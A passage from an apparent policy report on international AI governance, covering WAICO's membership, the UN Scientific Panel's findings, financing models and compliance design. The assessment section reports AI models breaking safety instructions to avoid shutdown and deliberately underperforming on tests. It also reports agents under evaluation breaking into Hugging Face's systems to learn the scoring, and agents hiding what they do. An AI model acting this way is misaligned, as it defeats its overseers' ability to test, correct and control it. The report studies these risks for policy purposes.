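| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
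| African Union AI strategy | States of the region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |

Guey and colleagues argue that WAICO would fill a gap because no existing multilateral body is open to every state without a test of values and also has a programme centred on development. None of the eight Western-led instruments in their sample gets the top score for development, and six get zero.

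The contrast between the Western-led bodies and the rest is fairly clear, but the evidence for the empty position is weaker. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state, has the top score for development and falls on the positive side of the index. Only half a point, the smallest step a coder can make on a single principle, separates it from China's 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues did not test whether a second group of coders would reach the same scores. The index also has three principles on one side and two on the other, so a document that stressed all five equally would score +1. Guey and colleagues defend leaving out the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that works on the digital divide, by describing it as a technical agency with no general role in AI governance. This is reasonable but makes the empty position narrower.

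Comparing promises with finished institutions is also a problem. The paper acknowledges that its account of WAICO relies on a founding statement, while its accounts of several other bodies rely on negotiated legal texts, and that early declarations tend to be broad. At that point WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but nobody had said who would pay for it or how it would make decisions.

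### What WAICO has become

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that more states signed later that month, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month.

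SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين* reports that Pakistan's foreign minister put membership higher, at about 50, and said he expected the governing board to meet for the first time in mid-December. The figure of 38 is better supported because it comes from the Chinese government, which keeps the treaty's records, and Russian reporting agrees with it. In November, China's foreign ministry was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation.

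WAICO's planned work is mostly coordination and help for developing countries. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists the exchange of experience and technology, the alignment of national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. None of these activities involves checking members' conduct. At WAICO's launch conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Training is help in kind, so it overlaps with finance.

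Guey and colleagues had set out three testable expectations, one of which was that the World AI Cooperation Organization's members would be mainly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies. The first 29 members, listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, fit this well. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, and none belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

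The draft also predicted that WAICO would impose no political condition on members. China has kept its invitation general. Its ambassador in Washington called on the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The members range from Cuba to Oman.

The remaining expectation was that few signatories would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Of the first 29 signatories, three belong to the partnership (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia). Kenya, another signatory, joined the international network of AI safety institutes.

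All three expectations have held so far, but this is only weak evidence for the theory. The same membership would result if Western governments stayed away from any organisation based in Shanghai, whatever its entry rules or programme. A better test will come when members disagree about money or standards and WAICO has to choose between breadth and effectiveness.

### Forum shopping and competing institutions

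A dissatisfied government can take its case to another existing body or help create a new one to contest the rules of established institutions. Julia Morse and Keohane called the second strategy "competitive regime creation" in 2014.

WAICO fits part of this description. Guey and colleagues say early in their draft that WAICO is best understood as competitive regime creation. Later they write that the evidence best fits a different role, in which WAICO gathers developing countries, helps them form a common position and carries it into larger forums. Such a caucus would make the UN's meetings more important, since it would need somewhere to present its position.

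Reports of the launch differ in the same way. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, while Klerk.ru reports that WAICO treats the UN as the central platform. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips against China. The rivalry with the United States is easier to see than any rivalry with the UN. The clearest sign of competitive regime creation would be a standard that contradicts an existing one, and WAICO has so far published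 none.

Members are already using the new forum for their own causes. At a first WAICO meeting in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries and warned against technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran, which is under heavy American sanctions, could make the same complaint at the UN, but there it would face the governments that impose the restrictions, which are not in WAICO. Klerk.ru reports that Russia promotes its approach to AI through WAICO, the UN's Global Dialogue, the BRICS group and several regional organisations.

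The harm from forum shopping depends on the function. If two bodies convene the same governments, officials lose some time to extra meetings. Two assessment bodies may disagree, which can be useful if both publish their methods, although ministers will be tempted to quote whichever report suits them. Forum shopping does the most harm in compliance. Suppose one body finds that a state let a developer release a model above an agreed capability threshold, and a second body clears the state. With no common authority above them, both verdicts would stand, and the state would cite the one it preferred. No two AI bodies can yet issue such verdicts against states, so for now WAICO and the older institutions are competing over members and agendas.

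## Assessment: who establishes what frontier AI can do

Unlike compliance, assessment of frontier AI has already begun internationally. Two groups of experts publish global reports on the science, and a network of national institutes tests models. Their work differs because assessment includes at least three activities. Synthesis means collecting published evidence and judging what it shows. Measurement means testing a model to produce new evidence. The third activity is advising on remedies, which means estimating what a safeguard would cost and whether it would work.

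A body that is good at one kind of assessment may be badly placed for another. People who synthesise research need time and wide reading, but not access to the model. Testers do need that access, and anyone who estimates the cost of a safeguard has to know the industry well.

### Who does each job now

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report both synthesise existing research. The Panel conducts no research of its own, according to Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The Safety Report concentrates on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers benefits in fields such as farming, health and education.

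The Safety Report and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are less independent of each other than they look. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. The Panel's preliminary report (2026) also cites the Safety Report for several central points, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. If both reach the same conclusion, a government should not count it as two separate confirmations.

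National AI security institutes measure what frontier AI can do. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a network of them in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, although the Panel's preliminary report still calls it the AI Safety Institutes Network. In a first joint exercise in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, for problems such as leaking sensitive data. Open-weight models suit joint testing because each institute can run its own copy without permission, whereas a joint test of the most capable closed models needs the developer's cooperation.

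No international AI body regularly advises on the cost and feasibility of remedies, as the ozone treaty's technology panel does for its parties. The UN Panel suggests some improvements to testing, such as having models carry out realistic tasks, and notes that these tests cost more to build than a quiz, but does not estimate how much more. The Panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured. It plans a brief on the subject. For now, a minister who wants to delay the release of open-weight models has little basis for comparing the gain in security with the loss to, for example, a clinic that has adapted such a model to read medical images.

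### The UN Panel's mandate and members

The General Assembly established the Panel on 26 August 2025. Its resolution asks the Panel for an annual summary report, and for thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. Both should inform policy without prescribing it. The Panel must also present its findings at every Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The resolution excludes military AI. The Panel takes this to also exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technology, to the extent that it concerns the military.

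The Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). The Secretary-General recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The United States voted against the appointments. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the Panel with Bengio.

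The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model, test results or records of an accident. It therefore depends on what companies, institutes and academics choose to publish or share.

It has worked quickly. Its members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

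### What the preliminary report concludes

The Panel's main conclusion about frontier AI is that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Some of the evidence comes from benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that its makers designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The Panel also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

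But the Panel itself describes serious problems with such tests. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, which inflates its score, or it may recognise the test and deliberately do worse. When several models score almost perfectly, the test can no longer show which is more capable. The trend is clear enough to establish rapid progress, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold.

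The Panel's evidence on cyberattacks is closer to real use. It reports that advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software within a few weeks of testing. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from advanced models, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

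Memorisation cannot easily explain how a model found a flaw that nobody had reported. However, the Panel's account relies heavily on Anthropic, which developed the model, and on Mozilla's engineers, who used it. The Firefox figure also depends on how hard the engineers looked and does not show how serious each bug was. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model separately, which gives governments a partial check.

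The Panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, citing laboratory experiments in which models violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Studies also suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but the Panel could not yet say with confidence how large the risk from biological weapons is.

### The September brief on losing control

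The Panel's first thematic brief concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The Panel released its brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. It defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the UN's press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says three conditions came together in the incident: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that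 allowed it.

The Panel offers two explanations. The simpler one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and safeguards had fallen behind capabilities. If so, better isolation of the test systems might have prevented the attack. The more worrying one is that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Better isolation would then help only until the agents learned to get around it.

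Both explanations could be true, and the incident alone does not show how much each contributed. It shows that agents can carry out an attack like this outside a laboratory, but not how often such attacks will happen, so the Panel also draws on wider research into misalignment. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

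The press release goes further, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one incident and mostly experimental research. The UN also issued the brief as an advance unedited version, and thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments therefore received an answer quickly, but outside scientists had less opportunity to correct it.

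### Whether governments should approve the findings

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers.

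The IPCC, the climate panel, gives governments a large role. They help define the questions and review the drafts. Scientists write the long reports, which governments accept as a whole, but government delegates must agree by consensus on every line of each summary for policymakers. The scientists check that any new wording still fits the underlying report. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily reject it in later negotiations.

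The procedure can also weaken a summary. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures remained in the longer report, but a minister who read only the summary would not have seen them. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, so a report begun when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 would only now be coming out.

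Before the General Assembly made its decision, the Oxford paper *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a compromise in which a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report and a separate council of 40 states would approve it. The council would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority. Changing the experts' text would also require a two-thirds majority, but any member state could add a dissenting footnote. The table compares the proposal with the IPCC and with the Panel that the UN created.

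| | IPCC | Oxford proposal | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | Teams of scientists | 15–20 experts, drawing on four working groups | 40 experts |
| Who can change the text | All member governments, by consensus (summaries only) | Two-thirds of a 40-state council | Only the Panel |
| Usual interval | 6–7 years | 1 year, with half-yearly working group reports | 1 year, with briefs in between |

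The Oxford proposal would prevent one government from holding up a sentence. If all 40 states voted, changing the text would take 27 votes. But 14 states could block approval of the whole report, and Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then. A large coalition would also have more power than it has at the IPCC, because 27 states could overrule the experts on a point of science. As a safeguard, the working groups would publish their own preliminary reports first, so readers could see what the council had changed.

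The General Assembly chose a single panel with no council of states above it. The panel's members had full discretion over the preliminary report, which expressly does not represent the views of the UN or of any government. This arrangement made the ten-week brief possible, but it also means no government has committed itself to any of the findings.

Having governments approve the text seems a poor fit for reports on new AI capabilities, since a delay of even a year could make them out of date. The ozone treaty gives findings political weight in another way. Its parties cannot edit the technology panel's reports, but they commission them and then have to make decisions that depend on the answers. The UN Panel has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states, so governments could start by asking it specific questions.

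Independence from companies is a separate problem. Oweke points out that four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Morse and colleagues would bar people with significant ties to industry or government from the expert committee, but allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group. This is a reasonable compromise because company researchers know things that outsiders do not. The arrangement would need clear rules on conflicts of interest, and Oweke notes that the General Assembly's resolution did not even set out how the Panel should adopt its procedures.

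### Evidence that arrives too late

The Panel takes the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the Safety Report. Policymakers make better decisions about AI when they have good evidence, but they may miss the chance to act if they wait for it. Biological weapons are the hardest example. Conclusive evidence that AI helps amateurs build such weapons might come from an attack, but restrictions imposed too early could hold back medical research for no benefit.

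The Panel's working methods make the dilemma harder. The UN describes the Panel as an "early-warning system", but Ressa told reporters that it required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Waiting for broad agreement will reduce mistakes, but it will also delay some warnings, because scientists rarely agree about a danger when its first signs appear.

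Publishing disagreements is one way to avoid this. Morse and colleagues suggest that the annual report include all credible positions on an issue. The UN Panel's mandate also covers disagreements, so the Panel could report, for instance, that a third of its members consider a risk serious, and explain what evidence would change the others' minds. Governments would then have an early warning and some idea of how far to trust it.

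Better assessment cannot remove the dilemma, because rule-makers still have to decide how much evidence is enough. They could agree in advance that a specified test result will trigger a temporary restriction, even if experts disagree about what the result means. The assessors would then only have to report the result, and ministers would not have to start negotiating during an emergency.

### Getting access to the companies' data

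The biggest weakness of a separate assessment body is that companies hold the most important evidence: the models, the unpublished test results and the records of how their systems behave in use. The Panel notes that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models and that, despite some legal disclosure duties, government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

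A tester who can only send questions to a model and read its answers may not notice that the model is deliberately underperforming. Researchers are developing methods to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. For an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, investigators also need the agents' messages and the logs of the systems the agents used.

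Voluntary access is the quickest arrangement to set up because a company can give a trusted institute an unreleased model without waiting for a new law. The company may also be more open if it knows that the institute cannot punish it. Morse and colleagues propose an advisory council of companies that would meet the experts at least three times a year, partly because they hope regular contact would encourage companies to share more. But a company can stop cooperating when the results become embarrassing, and one with a lot to hide has less reason than others to take part.

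National institutes could obtain the data under domestic law instead. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, including models from foreign companies that sell in Europe. The institutes could then send their results to the Panel in a common format. Global Observatory describes similar arrangements in health, aviation and nuclear safety, in which national bodies assess risks and UN organisations compile the results. The drawbacks are uneven quality and late or incomplete reports.

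For frontier AI, this route would also depend heavily on the governments of the United States and China. According to the Panel's preliminary report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and those in China produced 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. If either government decided that a result was a matter of national security, the Panel might never see it. Joint tests would help, because a government would find it harder to suppress a result that institutes in several other countries also had.

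A treaty could give international assessors a right of access that neither a company nor its government could refuse. No AI treaty in force does this. The drafters would have to decide which models the right covered, whether assessors could examine a model's internal activity or only its answers, and how to protect trade secrets. Negotiation and ratification would probably take years, and states would almost certainly exclude military systems.

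A treaty right would also bring assessment closer to compliance. If a company expected the assessors to pass their findings to a body that could penalise it or its government, it would have a reason to disclose as little as the treaty allowed. The treaty could forbid the assessors to share these findings, but they would then have to keep any breach they discovered from the body responsible for dealing with it.

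## Finance: who pays, and for what

A government that funds an assessment panel or an inspectorate can weaken it by withholding money, even if a treaty forbids governments to instruct its scientists or inspectors. An AI regime must cover three separate costs: running its institutions, helping countries that lack the capacity to test and regulate AI, and compensating states that accept limits.

### Three bills, three kinds of payer

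Running costs include salaries, computing and travel. Every state can use a published risk assessment whether or not it helped to pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Compulsory dues address this problem. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) recommends tying dues to what members gain. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges states by the tonnage of their merchant fleets.

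An AI body could set each country's dues by the computing capacity of its data centres. The United States and China would then owe the most, and either could threaten to stop paying. Curl suggests capping each member's share to discourage gaming, and a cap would also weaken this threat. He would also consider separating votes from dues, as the European physics laboratory CERN does by giving every member state one vote regardless of its contribution.

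Capacity-building money might pay for a poor country's first few model testers, or for lawyers to draft its AI law. Donors give this money voluntarily and will want a say in how a fund spends it, while recipients usually know better which gap to fill first. Such a fund suits a board on which each group can block the other, as in the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund.

Compensation is harder to arrange. Suppose a government cancelled a planned data centre because a treaty capped training compute. The states that feel safer under the cap are the natural ones to pay, but nobody can observe the models that the data centre would have trained, so the two sides will disagree about the size of the loss. They would do better to negotiate a formula once, by consensus, and write it into the treaty, because a board vote on every payment would reopen the negotiation each time.

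### What twenty organisations cost

Curl compared the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated what an AI body would cost for each of six functions. His estimates, published in October 2024, use annual budgets that were recent then, so they do not reflect later increases in the price of AI talent and computing.

| Function of the AI body | Curl's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | $5 million–$50 million |
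| Political coordination | $50 million–$500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million–$500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion–$10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion–$10 billion |

The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so the estimates are rough. Costs differ between functions mostly because the bodies have to buy different things. The IPCC costs about $10 million a year because its scientists are volunteers, while member states spend $3 billion a year on the International Space Station. Curl expects an AI panel to cost more than the IPCC, because it would have to update its reports more often and could not rely on unpaid experts to keep up.

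Budgets also depend on how much an institute sets out to do. Curl puts the budget of Britain's AI safety institute at £100 million (about $132 million) and that of its American counterpart at $10 million. The British institute also awarded research grants, while the American one concentrated on testing models. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the British government announced the £100 million in 2023 as start-up money for the institute's predecessor.

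### Pricing a small system

These budgets allow a rough estimate for a system with an assessment secretariat, a testing network and an inspectorate.

The cost estimate for the secretariat starts from the IPCC's $10 million. Paying 40 experts, the number on the UN Scientific Panel, $150,000 each to work half-time would add $6 million.

This estimate for the testing network assumes that existing institutes stay on their national budgets. The new costs are a central office and five institutes in developing countries. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) puts the minimum for a new international body at $5 million to $7 million a year, so the estimate uses $6 million for the office. It uses $10 million for each new institute, which is what the American one cost.

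The closest model for the inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which spends roughly €150 million (about $160 million) a year on checking some 1,300 nuclear sites. AI inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit, since Curl counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. But each inspection would need scarce specialists and a lot of computing. Half the nuclear figure is a guess at the inspectorate's yearly budget, allowing for both the smaller number of sites and the expense of each inspection.

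| Part | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment secretariat | $10 million + 40 × $150,000 | $16 million |
| Testing network | $6 million + 5 × $10 million | $56 million |
| Inspectorate | half of $160 million | $80 million |
| Total | | $152 million |

The $152 million total depends most on how much testing the new institutes do. If each had the British budget, the network alone would cost $666 million. Both figures are small beside private investment. Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, according to OECD figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), and $152 million is about 0.06% of that. Curl argues that a lack of political will limits several of these functions more than a lack of money does.

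Companies could pay part of the inspectorate's cost. Curl proposes that member states require audits of leading developers and that the international body charge about $200,000 per audit. Auditing 45 companies would raise $9 million, which he rounds up to $10 million, or about a ninth of the total cost. States would have to fix the fee in advance and forbid companies to choose their auditor, or inspectors would have a reason to please the firms that paid them.

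### The Global Partnership on AI runs short

Even a small budget can fall short if nobody guarantees the money. The Global Partnership on AI started with 15 members, and Canada and France designed it around expert groups run from centres in Montreal and Paris. To attract members, the founders let them expect contributions to be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The centres belonged to the Canadian and French systems, and Brookings describes it as nearly impossible for one government to give money to another's centre.

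The uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover, and the Partnership lost its early momentum. In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Partnership would merge with its own AI work, which is funded by both regular dues and voluntary project money. The Partnership had also struggled because members felt that two countries controlled the work, and because the experts expected to recommend policy while several governments wanted them to build practical tools. Brookings proposes an inexpensive remedy for the funding problem, which is to guarantee a new body's minimum budget for five years.

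UN work on AI has also depended on donors. The UN's donor-backed Digital Cooperation Fund (2025) lists the UN's former advisory body on AI among its projects. Donor funding is acceptable for a temporary group, but a permanent assessor or inspectorate will sooner or later publish something a donor dislikes. Curl's rule is that a body should be able to perform its core functions without voluntary contributions. The World Health Organization would fail that test because voluntary contributions make up over 75% of its budget.

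### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The same advisory body recommended a global fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for financing options, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* required to be voluntary. He delivered them in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

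His report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would concentrate on the lowest tier, where private investors see little return. It would help each country obtain a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would move a group of countries up one tier within two to four years. In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of that range, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*.

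The fund remains a proposal. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that it would not be set up until September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). In mid-September, dpa-AFX (2026) still described it as something Guterres had called for. No government or company is known to have pledged money to it.

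Developing countries want the fund. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for it in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written submissions before that meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The likely donors are less enthusiastic about UN work on AI in general. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, after the United States and the European Union objected. Although the vote did not concern the fund, it is a poor sign because the fund depends on voluntary donations.

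Private donors may prefer to spend their money themselves. 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* reports that the Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion over two years to AI in health, education and farming, and to data in under-represented languages. That is a third of the UN target for similar purposes, and the foundation does not have to share control of the money.

Guterres's report also suggests that technology companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. On $1 trillion of transactions, this would raise $100 million to $500 million. The report cites as a precedent the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But governments such as France's required passengers to pay that charge, so it is weak evidence of how much companies would give voluntarily.

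The fund would be guided by a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of beneficiaries and other stakeholders, and independent panels would assess its investments. The report leaves open how many seats each group would have and how they would vote.

Even if fully funded, the fund would cover only part of the cost of building capacity. It would train officials to write AI laws, but most of its purposes are about using and adapting AI. A country could reach the next tier with a public data centre and several medical projects and still have nobody able to test a frontier model. If governments also want the fund to support control of frontier AI, they should set aside a share for testers and regulators.

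### Two ways to share control of a fund

The Green Climate Fund's board divides its 24 seats equally between donors and recipients, with 12 for developed countries and 12 for developing countries. Governments agreed to create the fund in 2010, and it approved its first projects in November 2015. For years every decision needed consensus. At a meeting in South Korea in July 2018, members argued at length over the agenda and approved no projects, and the executive director resigned. In 2019 the board agreed to allow a vote when consensus fails. A decision then needs a four-fifths majority, and four members from either group can still block it.

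Gavi, which has helped poor countries buy vaccines since 2000, has a broader board. Donor governments and recipient governments received five seats each, alongside UN agencies, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, vaccine makers, civil society and independent members. Neither group of governments can control the board or block its decisions alone. Recipients also pay a rising share of vaccine costs as their incomes grow. Gavi reports that it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children.

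Gavi's board probably explains only part of the difference. Measles vaccine works in much the same way everywhere, while a sea wall has to be designed for a particular coast. AI capacity is more like the sea wall, because testers in Nairobi and Dhaka may need different languages, computers and legal powers. An AI fund with a board like Gavi's could therefore still be slow.

Gavi's experience also shows the risk of paying for results that recipients report themselves. In an early scheme, it paid countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In a 2008 paper in *The Lancet*, Stephen Lim and colleagues checked the official figures against household surveys. Countries had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys supported only 7.4 million. Based on the surveys, Gavi should have paid about $150 million,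 but it had paid about $290 million.

Guterres's report recommends performance-based grants for AI, modelled on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Recipients could inflate a count of trained officials much more easily than a count of vaccinated children, and there are no household surveys to correct it, as there are for vaccination. An AI fund would need someone other than the recipients to check results, and it should not count a national AI strategy as a result just because a ministry has published it.

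Gavi can also spend pledged money before donors pay it. Donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds that the pledges will repay. According to the United Nations, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the bonds' first five years. Guterres's report suggests AI bonds to fund data centres, among other things, but donors could still be repaying investors long after the data centres' processors were obsolete. Bonds would be better suited to training people and building institutions.

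### Should the money depend on compliance?

Funding gives a compliance body some influence it would otherwise lack, as Russia's case under the ozone treaty showed. A fund would also lose its donors if it kept paying a government that was hiding a prohibited training run.

But a donor can use conditions for purposes unrelated to the treaty. Curl notes that members of international organisations sometimes forbid the use of their money in countries they have sanctioned. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, told Gavi's donors that the United States would give nothing more until Gavi had regained public trust on vaccine safety. An AI donor could similarly require recipients to buy its companies' chips or reject a rival's models. Such pressure may work even without an explicit threat. Curl cites observers who suspect that the World Health Organization delayed declaring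 the coronavirus an emergency for fear of losing China's contributions.

Cutting off aid can also make non-compliance worse. If a country misses a reporting deadline because it has only one qualified official, stopping the grant that would pay for a second will not help it meet the next deadline. This argument is weaker for a government that has enough staff but conceals the facts.

Running costs, capacity building and compensation need different funding rules. Funding for the institutions' running costs should not depend on whether anyone approves of their findings. Capacity-building money should continue during most breaches, though a fund can redirect it to fixing the breach, or pay suppliers directly if it suspects fraud. Compensation should depend fully on compliance, because a state that breaks the limit has not delivered what the others are paying for.

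The body that judges compliance should decide whether a breach has occurred, and the treaty should state in advance how each finding affects payments. The fund would apply those rules and could not add its own conditions. A donor could still leave, but it would be harder for one to quietly pressure a single recipient. Curl recommends related safeguards from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, including a minimum number of donors for each project and a limit on any one donor's share.

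### What money can offer the leading AI states

The United States and China do not need a grant to hire testers, and no plausible fund could compensate them for holding back. Making up for just 5% of the world's AI venture capital in 2025 would cost a treaty about $13 billion a year, more than four times the Global Fund for AI's entire target. The American government also objects on principle. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

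A fund could still buy things that leading states want. Grants to secure weak hospital and government networks abroad would leave attackers fewer machines to use against American or Chinese targets. More testing institutes abroad could provide earlier warning of dangerous models, and if those institutes accepted one another's results, a developer might face one test instead of several. These benefits would give leading states a reason to pay into a fund, but little reason to accept limits on their own models. They are more likely to accept limits if a rival accepts the same ones and others can check compliance.

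Money has more influence on countries that host large data centres, or hope to, but do not train leading models. A company that wants to avoid limits at home might look for such a host. Grants for a regulator, and perhaps compensation for lost business, could persuade the government to turn the company away, though access to advanced chips may be a stronger incentive.

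## Compliance: who checks, who judges and who responds

A government can require compliance in return for money or chips only if somebody checks the facts, judges any shortfall and responds to it. One body can do all three, but some national plans for frontier AI already divide the tasks.

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that assigns each compliance step to a different actor, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the US Department of Commerce would review the largest developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. This protects developers from a hasty order, but the threshold for blocking a model is very high. The government would have to foresee the model soon causing over $1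 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale.

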